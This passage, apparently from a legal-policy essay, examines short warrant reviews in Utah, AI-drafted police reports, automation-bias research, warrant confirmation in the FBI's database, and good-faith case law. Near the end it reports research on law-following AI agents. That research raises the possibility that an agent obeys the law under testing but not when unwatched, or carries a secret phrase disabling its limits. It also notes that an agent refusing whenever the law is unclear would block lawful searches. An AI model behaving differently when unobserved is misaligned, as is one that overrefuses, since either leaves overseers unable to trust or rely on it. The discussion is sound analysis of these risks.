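A Utah officer picks a template, fills in the facts and submits the application. The judge on duty gets an alert and logs in. A clock starts when the judge opens the document and stops when the judge sends back a signed warrant or a refusal. The recorded time covers reading, deciding and issuing the warrant, as well as any minutes when the judge left the file open and did something else. If the clock worked properly, the recorded time is therefore the longest the judge could have spent reading.

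| Outcome | Applications | One in ten took at most | Half took at most | Average, without extreme cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
| Refused | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

*Times are in minutes and seconds.*

The median review took about three minutes, and judges reviewed 3,684 applications in a minute or less. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% after officers revised and resubmitted some of the rest.

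Refusals took more than twice as long as approvals, even though a judge could in principle refuse as soon as one required element was missing but would have to read to the end to approve. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges open an application expecting to approve it and slow down only if something looks wrong. The form may also account for part of the gap, because a judge has to give a reason for refusing but can approve by sending back a warrant that the system has mostly filled in.

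### Whether three minutes is enough to read an affidavit

The median approved affidavit was 979 words, which would take the average adult just over four minutes to read at about 238 words a minute, the typical speed for non-fiction. But judges probably read legal documents faster than most people, and they can skip standard wording and the paragraph on the officer's career. When the researchers used a language model to pick out the factual passages, the median length fell to 465 words, or about two minutes of reading at the average speed. The median time therefore doesn't prove that a typical judge skipped the facts, although it leaves less than a minute to think about them and issue the warrant.

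The fastest approvals are harder to defend. Judges approved 1,863 warrants within sixty seconds, excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions. The median affidavit in this group had 1,008 words, so they were not especially short. One contained nearly 2,700 words of dense argument for entering a home at night without knocking. The judge approved it in 46 seconds, which would mean reading about 3,500 words a minute.

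Across all approvals, the length of an affidavit had almost no correlation with the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). De Figueiredo said this suggests "a perfunctory reading" in *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, published by the university's news service, UConn Today. The coefficient alone is weak evidence for that, because a few files left open for hours can hide a pattern among thousands of others. After the researchers controlled for the judge's background, the district, the time and the type of crime, an extra 600 words went with about one extra minute of review, a pace that fits skimming better than careful reading.

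De Figueiredo and colleagues also read 231 randomly chosen approvals and 40 of those that took under a minute. Most met the legal standard, but several had little support. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat and wanted DNA from two people, without explaining what the DNA would show. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The warrant named no owner or place, so read literally it covered any matching phone. The affidavit did give a name, and the mistake probably did no harm. A judge could have noticed it by reading the warrant, but an invented sighting in an AI draft would be much harder to notice.

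### Differences between judges

Judges in the same district sometimes took very different amounts of time, which suggests that three minutes is not simply how long a competent review takes. Most judges had a median of two to four minutes, but twenty had a median of two minutes or less, and a few were close to one minute. In the most extreme district, the slowest judge typically took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Some judges approved nearly everything, while others in the same district approved less than 80%.

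These differences could partly reflect which applications each judge received. Judges review warrants in shifts, and some Utah officers told the researchers that they hold an application back until a more favourable judge is on duty. A judge known to be strict may therefore see fewer weak applications, and the approval rates would then understate how much judges differ in strictness.

Judges' reviews varied with their earlier careers in ways the researchers had not expected. Former defence lawyers approved warrants an adjusted average of more than two minutes faster than other judges, and former prosecutors were less likely to approve them. Perhaps both groups had learned where warrants tend to fail. The study cannot show that their earlier jobs caused these differences, but it gives little support to the idea that former prosecutors simply trust the police.

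### The innocent explanations

When the researchers showed early results to judges, many replied that not every warrant needs the same attention. They usually cited drink-driving cases, because officers apply for blood tests on a nearly identical form each time. Judges did approve those warrants faster, with a median time of 1:58, but excluding them raised the overall median for approvals only from 2:50 to 3:11.

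Other judges pointed to group investigations, in which an officer may submit several applications that differ only in the suspect's name. Removing these near-copies lowered the median slightly. Judges might also reread only the corrected part of an application they had already refused, but counting only first submissions raised the median by just three seconds.

Prior screening by prosecutors does not seem to explain why judges' reviews are so short, although removing weak applications would leave judges with less to do. Such screening is common in some Utah districts, though the Libertas Institute, a Utah advocacy group that wants stricter review, notes that the law does not require it. In the study, judges did not approve applications significantly faster when the affidavit mentioned a lawyer's review. When refusals and withdrawals were included, these applications took nearly two minutes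 longer than the others. Lawyers may get involved mainly in difficult cases, so the comparison doesn't show whether screening improves applications.

The study could not determine how many of the 98% deserved approval, because that would have required an independent judgment on each application. Many may have deserved it, since probable cause is a fairly low standard and officers have little reason to submit applications they expect a judge to refuse. The researchers lacked the text of refused applications because the state agencies they asked had not kept it. They also could not rule out that judges stopped reading once they had seen enough to justify a search. Stopping early would save time, but a judge could miss facts near the end of an affidavit that undermine those at the beginning.

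Utah's court system rejects the findings. It told KSL NewsRadio that it had pointed out errors in the data almost a year before publication, and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. An average of 12 minutes is compatible with a median of three, because a few very long reviews pull the average up. The study's average was about nine minutes after the researchers removed 17 extreme cases.

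A fault in the clock would be more serious. Some judges said the system had logged them out in the middle of a review, and if the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded times would be too short. De Figueiredo and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, but they concede that their version of the data would probably not have shown it. The judiciary could help settle this by publishing its own median review time and the records behind it.

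Utah may also differ from other places, though a reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that discusses new legal scholarship, thinks the same weaknesses are likely to exist in other states. Older evidence supports that view. In a study published in 1985, Richard Van Duizend and colleagues observed 84 warrant proceedings, which lasted a median of two minutes and twelve seconds.

### Electronic applications

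Before electronic systems, an officer who wanted a search warrant usually prepared the papers, travelled to a courthouse and answered the judge's questions. Now the officer can apply from a phone, and the judge can approve the warrant without speaking to anyone. Utah introduced its system in 2008, after a case in which police took a blood sample without a warrant because getting one would have taken too long. By 2018, at least 45 states had some form of electronic warrant.

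Pearl (2023), a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, argues in *On Warrants & Waiting* that the old inconvenience of applying for a warrant protected people. Officers who had to spend hours on an application had a reason to make sure the evidence was good enough, but those who can apply in minutes may as well try, since the worst outcome is a refusal. The judge also loses the chance to question the officer and assess their credibility. Pearl expects more applications, with less evidence behind them and less scrutiny of each.

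Applications in Utah did rise, from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 in 2019. Easier filing may have contributed, but so may the growing amount of evidence on phones and in online accounts. Pearl also writes in *Electronic Warrants Undermine Our Rights* (2025) that judges approve over 98% of electronic applications, compared with 92% of traditional ones. This comparison cannot show that the technology caused the difference unless the two groups contained similar cases. The 1985 figures are evidence against blaming electronic systems for hurried reading, because judges were just as quick before those systems existed.

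Most scholars who wrote about electronic warrants before Pearl welcomed them, mainly because police often searched without any warrant, under one of the many exceptions courts had allowed. Smith's *Press One for Warrant* describes how warrants had become the exception in practice, and *Swearing by New Technology* (2014) argues that modern methods can strengthen the Fourth Amendment. If a warrant takes ten minutes instead of three hours, an officer has less reason to avoid the judge. Even a brief review creates a record that a court can examine later.

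The strongest argument for fast warrant review comes from drink-driving cases. The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2021), reports that quick warrants let officers take blood sooner and so get more accurate evidence. Alcohol leaves the blood within hours, and the Supreme Court has held that this alone does not always count as an emergency, so officers often need a warrant quickly. Pearl's reply that police don't need a warrant in a real emergency therefore doesn't apply to many of these cases. About one in five approvals in the Utah study involved drink-driving.

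Pearl accepts electronic warrants for remote areas and disasters, but wants states to require a live phone or video conversation with each application. That seems a reasonable compromise, since the judge could ask where a statement came from. In Utah, judges told the researchers that they rarely speak to the officer. The case for a call is stronger when AI drafts the application, because drafting was the main work that electronic filing still required of the officer.

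### Officers who review AI-written reports

The officer should be the first person to read an AI draft. Companies sell drafting tools as a way to save time, and the time an officer spends on a report also gives a rough idea of how much checking is possible. Adams, Barter and colleagues tested whether the tools save time in *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports at a medium-sized police department. Reports written with AI drafts based on body-camera audio took about as long as those written without AI.

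The lack of time savings weakens the sales pitch, but it could mean better accuracy if officers used the time they saved on typing to compare the draft with their memory or the footage. They may instead have used it to fill in gaps and fix the style. The trial measured only how long officers took, so it cannot show whether they caught the errors that matter.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Axon's Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, citing an interview with a deputy chief, reports that reviewing the drafts cut into any time officers saved. The software also missed things that officers had seen but not said aloud.

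If a police department buys a drafting tool to save time and its managers treat fast reports as proof that the tool works, officers will learn to check less. The department could run a better trial by giving officers drafts with known errors, recording which errors they correct, and then checking whether their supervisors find the rest. Supervisors have a harder task because the officers were at the scene, while supervisors usually have only the report unless they open the recording.

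### What automation bias experiments show

Research on this problem began in aviation, long before language models. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid, and others had only the instruments. Those with the aid missed events it failed to announce and followed its advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be correct. On the monitoring task, they did worse than the students without the aid.

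A judge reading the AI draft in the Hart case could make both errors by accepting the clerk's supposed sighting and not asking where else Hart might have been that night.

Experience does not reliably prevent these errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that professional pilots in a simulator also relied on faulty automated cues. Some later remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there. Reading a confidently worded AI draft could similarly change what an officer recalls, which would make the officer's memory a less reliable check on the draft.

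Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not come close to eliminating it. The very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 45% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the least experienced fell from about 80% to 20%.

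Studies of public officials have had less alarming results. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not defer more to a prediction from an algorithm than to the same prediction from a human expert, though they may have trusted both too much. The civil servants may also have been unusually wary, because their experiment took place shortly after a Dutch scandal in which an algorithm had helped single out families who were wrongly accused of benefit fraud.

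The best evidence from a working court comes from bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would receive a computer-generated risk score and recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. This is evidence that judges do not automatically follow a machine, but it may have little bearing on warrants. A bail judge has other information about the defendant, usually hears from the defence, and can treat the score as one item among several. A judge who receives an AI-drafted affidavit has no separate account to compare it with and may have nothing else to read.

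### Planting errors

Inserting deliberate errors into a draft is one way to test whether reviewers read it. Axon offers police departments an optional setting that adds obvious errors to Draft One's narratives, and the officer must remove the errors before submitting the report.

Planting errors could help because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much like baggage screeners. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A judge who approves 98% of applications may likewise stop expecting to find a problem, and planted errors would make problems more common among the applications the judge reads.

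In a small experiment reported in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but they still did not check everything. The researchers concluded that the training might not be enough to prevent incomplete checking entirely.

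An officer can catch an absurd planted sentence by skimming and still miss a false statement about who held the knife. A plausible planted error would properly test whether the officer reads carefully, but if the officer missed it, a false statement could end up in a sworn document, and no court should take that risk with a real affidavit.

Courts could instead send judges occasional test applications that look real but lack probable cause, and cancel any warrant that results before it reaches an officer. The judges would know that tests occur but not when. The tests would also give researchers a set of applications with known right answers, which the Utah study lacked. The main drawback is that they would take up judges' time, and a court would have to make sure that they did not delay urgent applications.

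### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before accepting a machine's advice. Its 199 participants chose ingredients to make a meal healthier, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some made their own choice before seeing the AI's, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply showing participants the AI's explanation did.

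These designs did not eliminate overreliance on the AI, and participants gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best. The designs also helped most with people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the least help. An agency that lets its staff choose how the software works will probably end up with the version that protects recipients least.

The method suits administrative decisions in which the AI recommends an outcome, because the software can hide the recommendation until an official has opened the file and entered a provisional decision. It is less useful when AI has drafted the affidavit, because there is no recommendation to hide and the judge has nothing else to read. In those cases, the officer should write down what happened before opening the AI draft, so that a supervisor or judge could compare the draft with notes made independently of the software.

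Speed is the other difficulty. An official who is expected to clear a file every three minutes can enter "approve" as both the provisional and the final decision without reading much of the file, and the software would still record two judgments.

### Requiring reasons for approval

The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported a proposal from Libertas and Utah's defence lawyers to make judges write down exactly why they were granting a warrant. The courts objected that there was no evidence of judges violating anyone's constitutional rights. This objection didn't address the proposal's concern, because short reviews leave little evidence either way, while a written reason would show what the judge had relied on.

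Experiments on accountability have had mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reused their flight task and told some students they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors of both kinds. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they tried to make the professional pilots accountable. Pilots who already felt personally responsible for how they used the automation did check more, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

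The audience for the reasons may also matter. In their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock found that people think harder when they must justify a decision to someone whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants, they tend to supply it. A judge whose reasons only the police will read therefore has less incentive to look for weaknesses than one whose reasons might go to a randomly chosen colleague.

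Reasons can also become boilerplate. A judge could paste the same sentence into every warrant, or read nothing and have a language model write a different sentence each time. A short, specific requirement would be harder to evade. For example, a rule could require the judge to name the fact that links the suspected crime to the place, say where that fact came from, and identify the weakest point in the application. In the pharmacy burglary, a judge following this rule would have to ask how anyone knew that Hart had carried a bag into the building.

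Meeting this requirement would take a minute or two per warrant. Judges on duty in Utah also handle arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions, often at night, so courts might start by requiring it for home searches but not for routine blood tests. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest more funding for judges and specialist positions for warrant review, which would make the requirement easier to meet.

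They are sceptical of a simpler remedy, a timer that stops judges from approving too quickly, because the officer would wait longer but the judge could spend the time on something else. They prefer random audits, in which other judges, and perhaps defence lawyers, review a sample of past decisions. Studies of tax compliance suggest that people take more care when they know someone may check their work, though nobody has yet tested this on warrants.

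Courts with electronic systems could also tell judges how long their own reviews take. Judges who spoke to the researchers were shocked that any review took less than a minute, and the researchers suspect that nearly all judges overestimate the time they spend.

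## What the executing officer can check

When an order reaches the officer who will carry it out, the judge has usually signed it and the case file is elsewhere. The officer has the document, a phone or radio, and whatever is visible at the address. With these, the officer can often find out whether the order is genuine and still in force, but rarely whether the facts behind it are true.

### What is within the officer's reach

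| What the officer can check | How | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The named authority issued the order. | Look it up in the court's or agency's own system, or call a number from a directory instead of one printed on the order. | A forwarded file may differ from the text the judge approved. |
| It is still in force. | Read the expiry date and ask the issuing court or agency whether anyone has withdrawn it. | The person who answers may be reading an outdated copy. |
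| It names this person. | Compare the date of birth, photograph or fingerprints. | Two people can share a name and a birthday. |
| It names this place. | Compare the address and description with the building before going in. | The description may fit two apartments. |
| It has no visible defect. | Read all of it, including the signature, the date and the list of things to seize. | A complete and fluent order can still rest on invented facts. |

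The executing officer has to check that the place is the one named in the warrant. In 2017 an FBI team near Atlanta raided the wrong family's house after its leader, by his own account, followed a GPS device there. The duty to check continues during the search. In *Maryland v. Garrison* (1987), police had a warrant for a third-floor apartment and discovered that the floor contained two. The Supreme Court excused the honest mistake but said the officers had to leave the second apartment as soon as they realised it was separate.

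The executing officer usually cannot check the evidence. Courts often seal affidavits to protect informants or a continuing investigation, and an officer who reads one cannot tell from the text whether a witness really made the statements attributed to them. If an AI system ranked the suspects or recommended the order, the document won't show which facts led to that result, and an officer on a doorstep cannot rerun the system with one fact changed to see whether the result changes.

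Suppose a judge had signed the draft warrant for Daniel Hart's apartment in the pharmacy case. The officers at 12 Mill Street could confirm that the judge issued it that morning and that it names apartment 4B and the stolen oxycodone. The warrant would pass every check in the table, even though nobody saw Hart carry a bag into the building. Hart's address came from a two-year-old licence record, so the officers might question it if the mailbox for 4B showed another name.

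### Confirming a warrant found in the FBI's database

US police have a detailed procedure for checking arrest warrants listed in the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a database the FBI runs for police forces nationwide. Local agencies enter most of the records and remain responsible for their accuracy. The FBI's *Introduction* (2026) to the operating manual warns that a match, known as a hit, is not by itself probable cause to arrest.

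Imagine that an officer in Ohio stops a driver, and a search returns a warrant from a county in Texas.

1. The search software looks for surnames that sound alike and for the exact date of birth. For common surnames, it also compares the first initial. The hit may therefore concern someone else, so the officer compares the record with the driver.
2. The officer's agency asks the Texas agency to confirm the warrant, normally over Nlets, a message network for police. It marks the request urgent if the hit is the only reason for holding the driver, or routine if, for example, the driver is already in custody on local charges.
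3. The Texas agency has ten minutes to answer an urgent request and one hour to answer a routine one, at any time of day or night. Its staff check that the driver is the person in the record and that the warrant is still outstanding. They also decide whether Texas will have the driver brought back.
4. The Texas agency confirms the warrant, rejects it, or states how much more time it needs.
5. If it doesn't answer, the Ohio agency sends a second request, with copies to the officials who oversee access to the database for each agency. The official responsible for the Texas agency must then act, and the action must include cancelling the record. A third request goes to the FBI.
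6. If the Texas agency confirms the warrant, the officer can arrest the driver. The Ohio agency then marks the record to show that police have found the person.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hit Confirmation Policy*, a template for tribal agencies, allows an extension for routine requests only until 9 am on the next working day. These limits apply to the reply, while the Fourth Amendment separately governs how long the police may keep the driver waiting.

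Under the fifth step, an agency that does not answer loses its record. The burden of answering usually falls on the person instead, as it did under Robodebt and MiDAS, where a person who did not answer in time lost by default.

Agencies also recheck their warrants 60 to 90 days after entering them and then about once a year, when they must contact the court or another suitable source. If a judge withdrew a warrant the day after such a check, the entry could stay in the database for most of a year, so officers have to confirm each hit.

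Some NCIC records, such as those on suspected gang members, only warn officers about a person and need no confirmation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *24x7 Hit Confirmation Requirements* (2020) explains that these records typically do not establish probable cause for an arrest. A risk score from an AI system would fit best in that group.

Confirmation shows that a warrant exists, but the staff who answer the request do not review why the judge issued it, so a warrant based on a mistaken face match would pass easily. The procedure also covers only part of the country's warrants. State and local systems hold significantly more warrants than NCIC does, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Privacy Policies and Warrant Systems*, partly because agencies want to avoid maintaining NCIC records for minor offences.

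### When the record is out of date

In July 2004, police in Coffee County, Alabama, arrested Bennie Dean Herring on a warrant that a court had already recalled, according to the opinions in *Herring v. United States* (2009), which FindLaw reproduces. Herring had come to the sheriff's department to collect something from his impounded truck. An investigator, Mark Anderson, asked a clerk to look for warrants, and she found none. He then had her call neighbouring Dale County, where another clerk saw an active warrant on her computer. The Coffee County clerk asked for a faxed copy as confirmation.

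Anderson did not wait for the fax. He followed Herring out of the lot, stopped him, and found methamphetamine in his pocket and a pistol in his vehicle. The Dale County clerk, meanwhile, looked for the paper warrant and could not find it. She called the court and learned that it had recalled the warrant five months earlier. The check had exposed the error, but the news reached Anderson by radio 10 to 15 minutes after the search for a warrant began, when he had already stopped and searched Herring.

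In Alameda County, California, the court's own records contained errors after it switched to a case management system called Odyssey on 1 August 2016. KQED's *Alameda County Public Defender* reported that the county's public defender had listed 26 affected cases by November. By the end of January 2017, he had listed 51. Some of the people affected had spent time in jail because police arrested them on recalled warrants. The 51 cases also included people whom jails had held past their release dates and people whose misdemeanours were wrongly recorded as felonies, so not all of them were false arrests.

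On 17 January 2017, a court recalled a warrant for a man who had appeared at a parole hearing. According to KQED, the recall did not reach the electronic system. Police arrested him two days later, and he spent almost a week in jail.

The cause of the errors was disputed, but the arresting officer would have seen an active warrant either way. Tyler Technologies, which sells Odyssey, said the same software worked well in 23 California counties and that it knew of no fault that would produce these errors. A manager in the clerk's office declared that a company specialist had been unable to show her staff how to enter a judge's orders as the judge gave them. The presiding judge said the court had bought the system expecting to need fewer staff but had needed more.

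The Dale County clerk found the mistake because she looked for the paper warrant, a record that did not depend on her computer. An officer in Alameda who called to confirm a warrant might have reached someone reading the same uncorrected entry. Confirmation therefore works only if the person who answers checks the judge's latest order, or at least a record that court staff update separately. Neither county's system used AI, but officers would look up an AI-drafted warrant in the same kinds of databases.

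### Detention requests built from database searches

Jails have a similar problem with immigration detainers. A detainer is a written request from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for a jail to hold someone for up to 48 hours after they are due for release, not counting weekends and holidays, so that ICE can take them into custody. It is not a warrant, and no judge signs it.

The Ninth Circuit's *Gerardo Gonzalez v. Ice* (2020) describes how an ICE centre in Laguna Niguel, California, produced detainers. When police booked someone, a computer sent the person's fingerprints to federal databases. If they matched an immigration record, software searched ten databases and produced a summary, including a short statement about the person's immigration status. A contractor read the summary and made a recommendation, and an ICE officer decided whether to issue a detainer. The centre's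 staff did not investigate beyond the databases. The centre issued nearly 50,000 detainers in the 2019 fiscal year.

Gerardo Gonzalez is a US citizen. After Los Angeles police arrested him in December 2012, one database gave his birthplace as Mexico, and an ICE agent found no record that he had entered the country lawfully. A citizen may have no such record, but the agent concluded that ICE could deport him. ICE issued a detainer, under which the jail would keep Gonzalez for up to five more days if he paid his US$95,000 bail, so he did not pay. ICE cancelled the detainer within hours after he sued.

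Checking the form would not have helped the jail, because the form came from ICE, was current, and named the right man. The court described the fingerprint matching as very accurate, but ICE drew the wrong inference from the records attached to the match. The sheriff's department also complied with every ICE detainer at that time, so nobody there had a reason to ask how ICE had reached its conclusion.

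Evidence at trial indicated that ICE never took custody of up to 80% of the people for whom the centre issued detainers. ICE may have lacked staff, or some jails may have refused to hold people, so this figure is not an error rate. In 2019, the trial judge found the databases too incomplete and full of errors to show probable cause and barred detainers based on them alone. The Ninth Circuit overturned that ban because the judge had not fully assessed the databases' reliability or examined how often the system as a whole produced mistakes. But it also held that anyone a jail keeps on a detainer must get a prompt decision on probable cause from a neutral decision-maker.

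The parties then settled. The National Immigrant Justice Center, whose lawyers represented Gonzalez, reports that the agreement took effect on 4 March 2025 for five years. The California centre may not issue a detainer without neutral review unless the person already has a deportation order or a pending deportation case. It can still ask jails to tell ICE when they will release someone. Outside business hours, the centre handles requests for 42 states, so the settlement applies far beyond California.

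A jail officer still cannot check the databases, but can now spot some unlawful detainers by reading the form. The top right corner names the issuing office, and ticked boxes show the grounds. *Gonzalez v. ICE Litigation Against ICE Detainers* (2025), a guide for defence lawyers by the immigrant rights group ILRC, explains which combinations of office and grounds breach the settlement. AI-produced orders could carry similar information. If a warrant had to state that AI drafted the affidavit and name the person who checked it against the sources, an officer could at least notice when the name was missing.

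### When a signed order protects the officer

US law gives officers two reasons to care whether a warrant is sound. A court may exclude the evidence they find, and the person they searched may sue them for damages.

*United States v. Leon* (1984) limits the first risk. Police in California had searched several homes for drugs on a warrant that a judge had signed, and later courts found that the affidavit did not show probable cause. The Supreme Court admitted the evidence anyway. It reasoned that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and officers who reasonably rely on a judge's decision have done nothing to deter. This is the good-faith rule, although the test is what a reasonably well-trained officer would have known, so an officer's sincerity is not enough. Under *Leon*, reliance on a warrant does not save the evidence if:

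- the affiant misled the judge with statements the affiant knew were false or made with reckless disregard for the truth;
- the judge wholly abandoned the judicial role, as in *Decker*;
- the affidavit had so little support that no reasonable officer could have believed it showed probable cause; or
- the warrant was so defective on its face that the executing officers could not reasonably presume it was valid.

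Only the last exception depends on what an officer can see from the warrant alone. *Groh v. Ramirez* (2004) shows how it works when the officer risks being sued. Jeff Groh, a federal agent, applied for a warrant to search a Montana ranch for weapons, including grenades and a rocket launcher. His application listed the weapons, but in the space on the warrant for the things to be seized, he typed a description of the house. A magistrate signed the warrant, and Groh led the search, which found no illegal weapons.

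The family sued. Officials in the United States usually have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The Supreme Court denied Groh this immunity by five votes to four, because anyone who glanced at the warrant would have seen that it listed nothing to seize. The magistrate's signature did not protect him, especially as he had prepared the warrant himself. The appeal court had already cleared the officers under his command, who were entitled to take their leader's word that the warrant was valid, so the duty to read it fell mainly on the officer in charge.

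A visible defect in a warrant does not always remove the officer's protection. In *Massachusetts v. Sheppard* (1984), a detective investigating a murder could find only a warrant form for drug searches. He pointed this out to the judge, who said he would make the necessary changes but left the wording about drugs in place. The Supreme Court admitted the evidence because the detective had raised the problem and the judge had assured him that the warrant was in order. An officer who notices a possible defect is therefore better protected after asking about it.

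*Herring* extended the rule to a warrant that no longer existed. The Court voted five to four to admit the gun and drugs because the stale entry resulted from isolated negligence by someone other than the arresting officer. It had already admitted evidence in *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), where a mistake by court staff had probably caused the bad record. Evidence from an arrest like those in Alameda might well be admissible too.

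Justice Ginsburg objected in *Herring* that admitting the evidence left people with no remedy, since the arresting officer would be immune from a lawsuit. She thought excluding it would push departments to maintain their databases better. Dale County did not routinely check its warrant records and had no electronic link to the court clerk's office in the basement of the same building.

Under these cases, an executing officer has good reason to read the warrant but little reason to investigate further. An officer who investigates and learns that an important statement is false can no longer claim to have reasonably relied on the warrant. AI drafting tools may make this incentive more harmful, because mistakes like Groh's should become rarer, while reading the warrant still won't reveal an invented sighting in a sealed affidavit.

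Police departments have a stronger reason to check. Under *Leon*, an officer who obtains a warrant with a "bare bones" affidavit cannot cure the defect by having colleagues who don't know how the warrant was obtained carry out the search. The majority in *Herring* said that relying on a warrant system with proven systemic errors might be reckless. Alameda's public defender had filed motions about Odyssey in more than 2,000 cases, so a police department there would have found it hard to claim it didn't know about the problems. The same reasoning could apply to a department that knew its drafting tool invented facts. But as Ginsburg pointed out, a defendant without money will struggle to prove that a police database has systemic errors.

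### Whether officers should be able to send an order back

Officers already have some freedom to wait. Unless a warrant is about to expire, they can call the judge about a problem in the morning and search in the afternoon. They have less freedom to drop the search, because the standard federal warrant form commands them to carry it out.

A formal right to pause would be most useful when officers see something the judge did not know. If another family's name is on the mailbox for apartment 4B, a phone call could prevent a search of the wrong home. In Herring's case, Anderson knew the man he was following and would have had to wait about ten minutes.

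Delay can do more harm than that. A suspect who notices police outside may flee or flush drugs, and a drunk driver's blood alcohol falls while officers wait for an answer. The greater risk is that officers use a pause to avoid orders they dislike. In 1999, police in Castle Rock, Colorado, repeatedly told a woman to wait when she reported that her estranged husband had taken their three daughters in breach of a restraining order. He killed the girls that night. The order directed police to arrest anyone who violated it, but the Supreme Court held in *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) that she had no constitutional right to have them enforce it.

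Officers can also be eager to act against a particular person. Herring had told the district attorney that he suspected Anderson of involvement in the killing of a local teenager. Ginsburg concluded that Anderson wanted to arrest Herring and had checked the records to find a justification. An officer with that motive would be unlikely to use a right to pause.

A narrow right to pause would reduce these risks. The officer could use it only if one of the visible checks failed or a specific new fact contradicted the order. The officer would send a written reason to the issuing authority, which would have to answer within a fixed time, as agencies do for NCIC hits. Only that authority could withdraw the order, and officers could not pause when someone's safety was at risk. Supervisors could then compare whose orders each officer had questioned, which would help expose favouritism. The rule could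 be looser for tax demands and wage deductions, because a day's delay rarely prevents collection.

### Refusal by people and by AI agents

An officer can also refuse, even after the authority has confirmed the order. Tokson (2025) argues in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* that this possibility restrains people in power. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024 and sent troops to take over the National Assembly, staff and politicians barricaded the doors. The soldiers did not fire on them, and one who pointed his rifle at an opposition spokeswoman backed down after she asked if he was ashamed of himself. Tokson argues that automated forces would have followed their orders, and that replacing people with machines also removes potential whistleblowers.

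In his extreme example, soldiers could see the unarmed people they were expected to attack. An officer with a well-drafted search warrant or an official processing a wage deduction rarely gets such a clear sign that something is wrong. Human refusal is therefore a better safeguard against openly unlawful commands than against false facts in an ordinary order.

Software may eventually carry out some orders itself. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine government investigators that are AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer. These agents could apply for a search warrant and then collect the evidence online, perhaps by hacking into the target's devices. The incentives in *Groh* would not affect them, because an AI agent has no savings or liberty to lose. An agent trained only to be loyal, which O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call an "AI henchman",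 might break the law whenever that helped the person giving the orders.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore propose that AI agents with coercive government powers be trained to refuse illegal actions, even when instructed to take them. The law would give the agents duties but not necessarily rights. Congress could make such training a condition of funding and require an agency to show that its agents pass a specified test before using them. The requirement would cover core prohibitions, such as those in constitutional and criminal law, and could exempt harmless work such as designing leaflets for national parks. *Law-Following AI*, a longer article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, adds that suing the people behind an agent is a weak safeguard in government, where immunity often protects both officials and the state.

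O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that an AI agent might obey the law during tests but not when nobody is watching, or that someone might build in a secret phrase that switches off its limits. They also note that it is unclear how laws that depend on intent would apply to an agent, and that a president could argue that requiring agents to obey the law interferes with the executive's power to interpret it.

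The hardest problem is legal uncertainty. Ohio's courts have spent well over a year considering whether the evidence from Qeyeon Tolbert's apartment is admissible. An AI agent that refused whenever the law was unclear would block many lawful searches, while one that went ahead in every doubtful case would seldom restrain anyone. Its mistakes would also spread further than a human officer's, because officers differ in what they will refuse, while every copy of an agent would tend to make the same wrong decision. The company that trained the agent would also have considerable influence over what it treated as illegal. In doubtful cases, the agent should probably stop and refer the order to a named official, with a record of its reason and of anyone who overrules it.

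Such an agent would be most useful against plain violations, such as searching a phone without a warrant or after the warrant has expired. If it received only the warrant, it would have no more facts than a human officer has. But it could read a whole case file in the time an officer needs to read the first page. In the Hart case, an agent with access to the file could report, before anyone entered the apartment, that it gave no source for the bag.

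## What courts can examine

A judge can ask for material that an executing officer rarely sees, such as the notes, recordings and drafts behind an arrest report. In two rulings reported in November 2026, Commissioner Daniel Fenzel of the Maricopa County Superior Court in Arizona found that he could not properly weigh arrest reports because he didn't know how much of them AI had written. Police had made both arrests without a warrant, and Fenzel had to decide whether there was probable cause to hold the suspects. Probable cause is also the standard for a warrant application.

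### Two arrest reports

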